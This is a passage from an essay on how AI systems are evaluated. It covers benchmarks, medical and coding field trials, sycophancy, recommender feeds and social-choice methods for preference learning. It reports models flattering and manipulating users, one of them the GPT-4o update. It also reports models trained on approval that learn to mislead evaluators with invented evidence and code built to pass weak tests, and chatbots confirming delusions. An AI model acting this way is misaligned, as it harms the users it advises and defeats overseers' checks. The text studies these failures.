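*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. It warns that a high score on a benchmark with low construct validity may be "irrelevant or even misleading". Many of the benchmarks were meant to measure abstract qualities whose definitions experts dispute, and only about 16 per cent of the articles used statistical tests to compare models. Suppose one model scores 84 on a 100-question test and another scores 80. If their errors are independent, the standard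 error of the difference is about 5 points, so the lead may well be luck. The review also includes a checklist for authors, with items such as defining what the benchmark measures and justifying the choice of tasks.

Some tests of AI models have weaknesses because they reuse material written for people. For example, a mathematics competition that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model could solve every problem and still make mistakes when the same reasoning involves harder numbers. This limitation matters little when testing people, because anyone who can do the reasoning can use a calculator afterwards.

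*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tests 56 benchmarks for convergent and discriminant validity. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the other, and the two should correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of something else. This standard is hard to apply to AI models because larger models tend to be better at almost everything, so two benchmarks can correlate strongly even when they have little in common.

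Better benchmarks would make claims about models more trustworthy, but they would still leave out the people who use the models, and those people can greatly affect the outcome.

### Medical advice in a trial and in clinics

In a randomised trial published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 members of the British public written medical scenarios from a set of ten. Participants had to say which conditions might explain the symptoms and what they would do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group, whose members could use any source, such as a search engine.

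When the researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 per cent. Participants using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 per cent. They did no better than the control group at choosing the right action, and worse at identifying relevant conditions.

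*Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024, since revised) reports that participants in the trial left out important symptoms and didn't always recognise the right suggestion among the several that the models gave. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Tests using medical examination questions and patients simulated by another language model had not predicted how poorly real users would do.

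In Zave and Jackson's terms, anyone who infers from an examination score that the public will get good advice is assuming that people know what to tell the model. The trial tested this assumption, which proved false for these users. They were not solely to blame, since the models on their own chose the right action only a little more than half the time.

The participants were imagining an illness, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully or be too frightened to type. The three models are also old. A newer model that asks more questions might do better, and researchers should repeat the trial with one, because a higher examination score would not show whether it does.

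Even trained physicians may not benefit from using a language model. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases using their usual reference sources, either with or without GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

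A study at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, had a better result. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o that checks the electronic record at important points in a visit and warns the clinician of possible mistakes. Penda had earlier used decision trees for some common conditions, but these worked poorly for the variety of patients its clinicians see. Penda also learned from an earlier language-model assistant that the tool had to intervene without wearing clinicians out with alerts.

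The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians who had AI Consult with clinicians who did not. Independent physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, in relative terms.

This is much closer to the intended effect than an examination score, because the patients were real and the clinicians were doing their normal work. The tool also avoided the main difficulty in Bean's trial, because a trained clinician supplied the information as part of an ordinary record and the tool responded to the record without anyone having to ask the right question. The two studies don't contradict each other, since whether a model helps can depend on how it is used.

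The Penda study also has weaknesses. OpenAI, which makes the model, ran it with Penda. The reviewers judged written records, so a clinician whom the tool had prompted to write fuller notes might have looked more careful than one who did the same examination and wrote less. When the researchers asked patients afterwards, 3.8 per cent in the AI group and 4.3 per cent in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so a real benefit could be too small for this question to detect. The study is therefore much stronger evidence about the quality of care than about patients' health.

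### Software developers: time, activity and releases

Software would seem to be an easier case, because developers leave detailed electronic records of their work. Many studies have counted lines of code or completed tasks. But an AI tool can raise both counts without making anyone more productive, by writing wordier code or by leading developers to split one task into several. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, avoided this by having developers define their tasks before a random draw decided whether they could use AI. The researchers, from METR, then measured

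S = (expected time with AI allowed ÷ expected time with AI forbidden) − 1

so a value of −0.5 would mean that AI halved the time.

Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent longer. Economics experts had predicted a time saving of 39 per cent, and machine learning experts had predicted 38 per cent.

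Even after finishing their work, the developers wrongly believed that the tool had made them faster. A company that relied on their answers would have recorded a success. Users' approval is even less reliable when the system influences what they approve of.

Becker and colleagues did not claim that AI slows developers down in general. The participants knew their projects very well, and those projects had high standards and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The researchers also thought later models might do better, and they began a second experiment in August 2025 to find out.

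The second experiment had problems because developers had come to rely on AI. METR (2026) reports data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. Among the ten who had also taken part in the original study, tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Among the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true reductions were probably larger. More developers were refusing to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

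The random draw was fair, but it covered only the tasks that participants were willing to submit. One participant admitted to holding back tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without. This can greatly affect the results. Suppose a developer has five tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a sixth that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts her total from 30 hours to 12, a saving of 60 per cent. If she keeps the sixth task out of the experiment, the measured saving is zero.

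METR thinks AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, though its data are only very weak evidence of how much. It also found that some developers produced work of different quality with AI, or chose different types of task. In those cases, time saved is a poor measure of value, even if it is measured accurately.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed software further towards the people who use it. They studied more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete (from GitHub Copilot), agents that work alongside the developer (such as Claude Code), and agents that work on their own until a task is done (such as OpenAI's Codex). The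 table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three types.

| What the researchers counted | Multiple of the level expected without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Measuring the benefit of AI for the same developers would show an increase of more than 1,600 per cent in lines of code but 30 per cent in releases.

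Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to people, who still have to review the code and decide what to publish. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human attention. Suppose output depends equally on code A and human effort H, both starting at 1. With that elasticity, output is

(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

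If H stays the same, output rises by 24 per cent when A rises to 2.8, and by only 26 per cent when A grows indefinitely. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the increase in output is limited whatever the weights, as long as people do some of the work.

Releasing an app benefits no one until people use it, so the researchers looked at four marketplaces, including the Apple App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had grown moderately overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or good ones may need more time to find users, but the researchers can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

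Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Demirer and colleagues checked for bias from this in several ways, such as looking for differences before adoption and applying the same method to tools without AI. Their data also omit most software that companies write for internal use, including small programs that might save a department hours a week but never appear in a shop.

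### Which claims each measure can support

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen et al., 2025) proposes that evaluators start with the claim they want to make and then ask what evidence it needs. A high score on a mathematics benchmark may be enough to claim that a model can solve problems of that kind, but claiming that it can reason in general also requires evidence from other tasks. The same approach works for claims about a model's effect on society, which usually need evidence that nobody collected when testing the model.

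| Measure | Claim it can support | Evidence still needed for a claim about society |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | The model can do tasks like those in the benchmark | What people achieve with the model and without it |
| Users' own estimates | Users believe that it helps them | An independent measure of the same effect |
| Counts of activity, such as commits | People produce more of whatever the researchers counted | Whether anyone uses the extra output and gains from it |
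| Randomised trial with imagined cases | Access to this model changed, or did not change, these people's decisions | Results with real stakes, in the usual setting |
| Field study of professional work | Staff in these workplaces made fewer errors of the kind reviewed | What happened to the people they served |
| Outcomes for those people, compared with similar people who lacked the system | The system helped or harmed them over the period studied | Later effects, and effects on everyone else |

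A measure higher in the table is sometimes the better choice. A benchmark takes hours and can test a model before anyone relies on it, while a study of patients' health may take years and end after the developer has withdrawn the model. Even a large field study can miss rare harms, and error rates like Penda's would become less trustworthy if clinicians' bonuses depended on them. Failure on a benchmark can also be more informative than success, because a model that can't identify a heart attack from a full written description is unlikely to do so from a worried user's half-sentence.

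The bottom row has its own problem, because it assumes that the system doesn't affect people who don't have it. Suppose a company gives an AI tool to half its app developers, and their apps attract twice as many users as the other half's. A trial would show a large benefit. But if all the extra users came from the other half's apps, the public is using no more software than before, and giving everyone the tool might leave each developer with the same number of users as at the start. Detecting this requires measuring total use, as Demirer and colleagues did.

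## When the system changes the people who judge it

Total use shows how popular a product is, but not whether it makes people better off. The easiest way to find out is to ask them. Chatbot developers do this with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and they can train the next version on the ratings.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether a mole on his arm is harmless. It tells him that it almost certainly is, and he gives the answer a thumbs-up. Training on his rating and millions of others makes the next version slightly quicker to reassure people. He believes the answer, so he doesn't see a doctor and may not find out for years whether it was right. He also trusts the chatbot more when his next worry comes up. If the developer surveys its users about the medical advice, he will praise it, partly because the chatbot convinced him that the mole was harmless.

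A rating depends on both the answer and the person rating it. Training a system for higher ratings favours anything that raises them, including changes in the person. Surveying users whom the system has changed is therefore not an independent check on it. A survey would have exposed the problem with the overoptimised reward models described earlier, because people would have disliked the resulting answers, but it would miss this problem because the users approve.

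### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of what followed. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

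OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it follows the Model Spec and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and gives no weights, but invented numbers can show how it could happen. Suppose a candid reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the thumbs signal counts for a fifth of the total, the candid reply scores higher overall, 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for two fifths, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8.

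Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests on fixed sets of tasks, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the in-house experts who try out each new model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of the tests required for release measured. OpenAI had to choose between the users' approval and the testers' unease, and it released the model.

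By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

This behaviour had been against OpenAI's written specification all along. In the Model Spec of 11 April 2025, OpenAI wrote under the heading "Don't be sycophantic" that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them". The Decoder had reported on similar wording in February and said it was not yet clear whether OpenAI's next models would follow it.

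The specification was sound on this point, and the failure came when OpenAI turned it into a training objective. Verification should have caught the mismatch, but the release process had no test for that clause. The A/B test came closest to validation, but it relied on the opinions of the people the model was flattering.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over such behaviour even when A/B tests look good. Both measures address what went wrong. A third promise, to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction, is less convincing. It should help when bad advice does harm that the user notices, such as a failed business, but users who enjoy flattery may still be very satisfied after a year of it. Both accounts come from OpenAI, and neither gives the number of testers who objected or the size of the users' preference, so outsiders can't tell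 how close the decision was.

### Evaluators who approve of wrong answers

Flattery is easy to recognise once someone looks for it, but training on approval can also make wrong answers harder to detect. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known answers so that they could compare what people approved of with what was correct.

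In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. The researchers trained the models with signals that imitated human judgement. They used reward models trained on people's evaluations for the questions, and rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests. They then recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes for each question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes for each program. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether a model had produced an answer before or after training.

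| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

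Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After the training, evaluators in the top row did worse than random guessing between the two possible answers.

The evaluators' comments explain part of this. Before the training, a model arguing for a wrong answer often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards it argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests. The untrained model's attempt passed 58.3 per cent, and its mistake was easier to find.

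When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The problem was therefore the training signal, not training itself. The models were small and dated from 2023, and evaluators with an hour for each answer would have caught more mistakes. But people who rate a chatbot's answer with a thumbs up or down seldom spend even three minutes checking it.

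### Advice that changes the person who asked for it

Unlike Wen's evaluators, who misjudged an answer but did not act on it, people who ask for personal advice may follow it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. The models did so 49 per cent more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the poster in all of these, but the models took the poster's side 51 per cent of the time on average.

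The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives, over eight turns, with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either critical or about as sycophantic as commercial models.

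Participants who received sycophantic replies rated themselves as more in the right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a 7-point scale in the imagined quarrels and by 1.04 points in the live chats. They were also less willing to apologise or put things right, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points respectively. Half of their letters to the other person contained an apology or admission of fault, compared with three quarters in the critical condition. Yet they rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality and were more willing to return for advice. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI and not a person lowered their trust in it but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement.

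These experiments establish cause better than most evidence on the subject, because participants were randomly assigned to the replies they received. But they compare endorsement with criticism and have no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from each. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel vindicated. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions after a single conversation, and some participants who didn't intend to apologise may have done so later.

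*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary use instead, analysing 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. AI models graded each relevant conversation on whether it could distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, found in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three effects, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

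In some of the severe cases, Claude answered stories of surveillance and persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED", and users built on each confirmation. Claude rarely fabricated claims and more often agreed with what the user already suspected.

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted a false belief still held it, even when they had ended relationships or lost money because of it. A developer that relies on complaints will therefore hear about regretted messages but miss most of the false beliefs.

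User ratings were not a reliable warning either. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people's short-term preferences may conflict with their long-term interests, but add that people may want to defer to someone. They also found that a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher.

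The figures are rough because an AI model did the grading. Its grades were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but there are only four levels, so a grader that regularly confused "moderate" with "severe" could still reach that rate. The study covers one company's product, and two of its four authors work for that company. It describes patterns but doesn't show what caused them.

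An average can also hide harm concentrated in a few conversations. In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, only 2 per cent of whom responded well to manipulation. The models learned to identify and manipulate those users while treating everyone else properly. An A/B test of such a model would probably not reveal the harm.

### Psychosis and suicide

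Georgetown Law published its *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o case in response to a *New York Times* article about people whose conversations with chatbots had sent them "spiraling." Since then, some writers have stated as fact that sycophantic chatbots cause psychosis and suicide. The evidence comes from doctors, lawyers and the companies' own statistics, and each source supports a different claim.

In one case report, published in 2025, Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, described a woman of 26 with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot assured her that she wasn't crazy. She was also taking a prescribed stimulant and had been sleeping very little, and either can contribute to psychosis. The transcript is good evidence that the chatbot went along with a delusion, but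 it can't show whether she would have become ill without the chatbot. Long chatbot conversations can also be a symptom of mania, because people who are becoming manic often talk for hours and some will talk to a chatbot.

A group led by the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose use appeared to have had harmful consequences, such as stronger delusions. The true number could be much higher, because few clinicians ask patients about chatbots. However, the evidence linking chatbot use to harm in each case comes from the patient's notes.

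Lawsuits provide more detail but are less neutral, because each side chooses which messages to quote. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They claim that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and drew him away from his family. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that he had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, agreed in January 2026 to settle a case over the death of a 14-year-old boy, which leaves undecided whether the chatbot caused his death.

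The best-known figures for whole populations come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 per cent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, those shares are about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These figures show how many people in distress use ChatGPT, but not whether it caused or relieved their distress.

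A 2019 review by Hannah Jongsma and colleagues found about 27 new cases of psychotic disorders per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT's users are typical of the populations in that review, about 4,000 of them develop such a disorder in an average week for reasons unrelated to chatbots, and some will discuss their delusions with ChatGPT. Individual stories, however numerous, therefore can't establish that chatbots raise the rate, but they can't rule it out either. If chatbots raised the rate by a tenth, about 400 more people would fall ill each week, spread across so many countries that no single hospital would see a noticeable increase.

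A randomised trial could measure the effect on milder problems. In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues assigned 981 people to use different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks. Heavier users ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

Chatbots have probably made some people's delusions worse. Transcripts show them agreeing with delusional claims, and the experiments on quarrels show that agreement makes people surer of themselves. It is much less certain that chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how often that happens. Suicide is even harder to attribute to a chatbot, because it usually has several causes and the person who died can't explain them. But developers don't need proof of causation before they stop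 chatbots from confirming delusions, such as a user's belief that the neighbours are spies.

### Feeds that change what people choose

Social media companies had this problem before chatbot developers did, with clicks in place of ratings. Their ranking systems predict which posts a user will like, reply to or share, and show those first. In February 2023 Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's system with 806 users. They collected the tweets at the top of each user's personalised timeline and the latest tweets from the accounts the user followed, then asked the user about all of them in random order.

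Among political tweets, 62 per cent of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological timeline. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46 per cent of the algorithm's political tweets and 38 per cent of the chronological ones. Users said that the algorithm's political tweets made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer those tweets to the chronological ones. They did slightly prefer the algorithm's selection overall, so engagement had some value as a proxy, but it failed for politics. When the researchers reordered the tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility decreased, but users also saw less from the other side, which could strengthen echo chambers.

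The audit compared two measures of what people wanted at one moment, but didn't test whether the feed had changed them. Germain Gauthier and colleagues tested this in an experiment on the same platform later in 2023, published in *Nature* in 2026. They randomly assigned about 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more active on the platform, and their opinions on some current issues became more conservative. Switching the other way had no comparable effect.

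The researchers explain this asymmetry by saying that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after the researchers switched it off. Anyone who later treated the list of followed accounts as a record of what those users really wanted would have been measuring the algorithm's earlier influence. The same may be true of the chronological timeline in the Twitter audit, since users had built their lists while earlier versions of the algorithm were recommending accounts.

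The experiment found no significant change in which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side, and it covered only one platform in one country. Still, it shows that a feed can change people's choices, and that those choices can later seem to justify the feed.

### Which preferences should count?

Even a developer who could read people's preferences perfectly would have to decide which ones to use. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, calls it "performative target shift" when an AI system influences the preferences by which people will later judge it. Micah Carroll and colleagues, including Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, formalized the problem in 2024. Their model allows the reward function, which is usually fixed in training, to change over time, partly through the system's own actions.

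Suppose a woman opens a video app every evening for ten weeks. If it shows her the cookery videos she already likes, she gives each week a score of 6, and her tastes stay the same. If it shows her opera, she gives the first two weeks a 2, then acquires a taste for it and gives each of the remaining eight weeks a 9. Furious political commentary could produce the same scores as opera.

| Preferences used to judge all ten weeks | Cookery | Opera or outrage | Where the rule fails |
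|---|---|---|---|
| Those she has in each week | 60 | 76 | It rewards turning her into someone who is easier to please |
| Those she has at the end | 60 | 90 | It approves any change that she endorses afterwards |
| Those she had at the start | 60 | 20 | It gives the app a reason to stop her from ever developing |
| Those she would have had without the app | 60 | 20 | Nobody can observe them, and they aren't necessarily better |

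The bottom row assumes that her tastes would not have changed on their own. All four rules give opera and outrage the same total because they use only her scores, which are identical for both. Most people would say she gained from opera and lost from outrage. To justify that, they need to know how the change came about or have a view about which tastes are worth having.

Other rules limit the system's influence instead. A developer could forbid the app from changing the woman's tastes at all, but then it could never teach her to love something new, as a music teacher might. The developer could instead allow a change only if both her earlier and her later preferences count it as an improvement. That would keep the app from drawing her toward outrage, but also from teaching her to love opera. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what the system should aim for and found that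 each either encourages influence that people would object to or is too cautious to be practical.

An app that maximizes only this week's score never starts users on opera or outrage, because that would score 2 this week instead of 6. But it may still flatter them, because people enjoy the first compliment. The thumbs signal in the GPT-4o update was based on short-term ratings like this, and it pushed the model towards sycophancy.

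Sharma and colleagues give priority to a person's deeper values over passing preferences. By that standard, a change is harmful if it leads people to judge or act against what matters to them. This fits ordinary thinking about manipulation, and it doesn't count the woman's enjoyment of opera as a harm. But the researchers concede that a person's authentic values are usually not visible in a transcript, so they measured only the potential for harm in most of their study. Somebody also has to decide which values are authentic, and a developer could easily conclude that they are the ones that keep people using its product.

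Consent is another possible test. The woman might ask the app to introduce her to opera and later be glad she did. People change themselves this way when they take up the piano or give up smoking. But the philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that people can't fully know in advance what some experiences will be like, or what they will want afterwards, so their consent to them is never completely informed. Sycophancy can also pass this test, because somebody may ask a chatbot for encouragement, receive far too much of it and remain grateful.

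A developer can still get evidence that doesn't depend on the grateful user. A pathologist can examine the mole, and the other person in a quarrel can say whether they received an apology. Cheng and colleagues judged advice about quarrels against the votes of strangers who had never seen the chatbot's replies. Strangers have their own biases and don't have to live with the result, but the chatbot hadn't been telling them they were right.

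## Whose needs a specification should serve

Validation concerns users, developers and society, and a system can serve one of these while failing another. When a chatbot gives flattering advice about a quarrel, it pleases the user and helps the developer keep a customer, but the other person in the quarrel may miss out on an apology. That person never uses the chatbot and so never rates it.

The dispute over Rekognition involved a similar conflict. Dobbe and colleagues observe that Amazon had settled the service's design with the private contractors who meant to use it. The ACLU was concerned about the people in the photographs, for whom a later correction of a false match would come too late. Publishing test results doesn't resolve such conflicts. Waymo regularly publishes safety reports on its self-driving cars, yet residents of Phoenix complained that nobody had asked them whether they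 wanted to be part of the company's test.

Gilbert (2021), in *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, argues that self-driving cars will change what roads are for, as ordinary cars did a century ago, when the idea of a jaywalker first appeared. Suppose a fleet saves each of 1,000 passengers three minutes by driving through a quiet street, where 200 families then stop letting their children play outside. The passengers will rate the service highly, but their ratings will leave out the families. To include them, the developer has to find and ask them, and somebody has to decide how many saved minutes would justify losing a street where children can play.

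### What comparisons leave out

Ratings can mislead even if everyone concerned provides them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Information about the Pell Grant, which helps students from poorer families, is a slight nuisance to most users and vital to the rest. Suppose answer A leaves the grant out and answer B mentions it. To put invented numbers on this, 60 per cent of raters gain 1 from A over B, and 40 per cent lose 5. The comparisons favour A, so training makes it more common. But the average effect of giving A instead of B is

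0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−5) = −1.4

If the majority gained 5 and the minority lost 1, the average effect would be +2.6, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that when the data omit something that affects raters' choices, such as family income, even unlimited comparisons may not show which answer is better on average.

They also prove that standard preference learning ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, provided it has enough data and can give each answer any score. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this rule favours answers most people find acceptable over answers that a narrow majority loves and everyone else hates, though critics say this rewards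 blandness. Another advantage is that the rule gives the same ranking as the average effect if raters differ only through random noise that is equally large for every answer. That condition fails in the grant example, because income affects raters' judgments of B far more than their judgments of A.

A developer could ask for ratings instead of comparisons, but would have to assume that one person's 5 means the same as another's. Ratings also invite exaggeration. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes a rater who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. If he reports 3, the average is 5, but he can pull it down to 4 by reporting 0. The median is 6 either way, and no rater can bring a median closer to his own view by misreporting. The median resists exaggeration because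 it doesn't depend on how far the other ratings are from it, but this means it also ignores how much a minority loses. In the grant example, the median effect of answer A is +1, so a developer who used the median would leave the grant out.

A developer can at least look for disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that give each answer a range of scores instead of a single number. They tested the method on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no label showing which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1 per cent of the time. A version that scored each answer by the low end of its range did so 13.4 per cent of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness was slightly lower, at 66.2 per cent compared with 68.2.

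Asking raters better questions would help more. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison from each rater is not enough to work out how common each type of preference is, but two from each are enough under some conditions.

### Voting cycles and Arrow's theorem

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 people rank three options, which could be three answers from a chatbot.

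| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Twelve people prefer answer A to answer B, 13 prefer B to C, and 15 prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majorities form a cycle, so whichever answer the developer picks, most people would prefer a different one. Standard voting methods pick different winners. The Borda count chooses C. Instant run-off, which eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, chooses A. Ranked pairs, which discards the narrowest majority in the cycle, chooses B. A reward model gives each answer one number, so its scores must contradict at least one of these majorities.

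In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking can meet four modest-sounding conditions only if it is a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail. First, the rule must work for any combination of individual rankings. Second, it must always produce a complete collective ranking without cycles. Third, if everyone prefers A to B, it must rank A above B. Fourth, its ordering of A and B must depend only on how individuals order those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

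Most voting methods give up independence, and the grant example shows what can then go wrong. If we add a third answer that is identical to B except for a typing mistake, everyone will rank it just below B. Answer A still wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others. Answer B wins 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against its flawed copy, an average of 70 per cent, so the Borda count now puts B first, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. B is the better answer in this example, but a typing mistake in another answer is no reason to choose it.

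Chatbots produce many near-copies of the same answer, so this could affect real reward models. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, though somebody still has to define what counts as close.

Arrow's theorem shows that no method of combining rankings can meet all of its conditions for every possible set of rankings. It doesn't show that all methods are equally bad, or that people can't make reasonable decisions together. If people disagree only about how cautious an answer should be, and each likes an answer less the further it is from their ideal, majority voting produces no cycle, and the median person's favourite beats or ties with every alternative. The theorem also concerns only rankings, so a developer who can measure how much people gain or lose has more options.

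Another option is to choose an answer at random. A maximal lottery sets the probabilities so that no other mixture of answers would win a majority against it on average. For the 23 people in the table, it gives A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11. Halpern and colleagues report that a training method called Nash learning from human feedback uses the same principle. Randomising may be fair on a political question, where any one answer omits somebody's view, but it is much harder to defend if two people with the same chest pain get different advice.

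### How a reward model can overrule everyone

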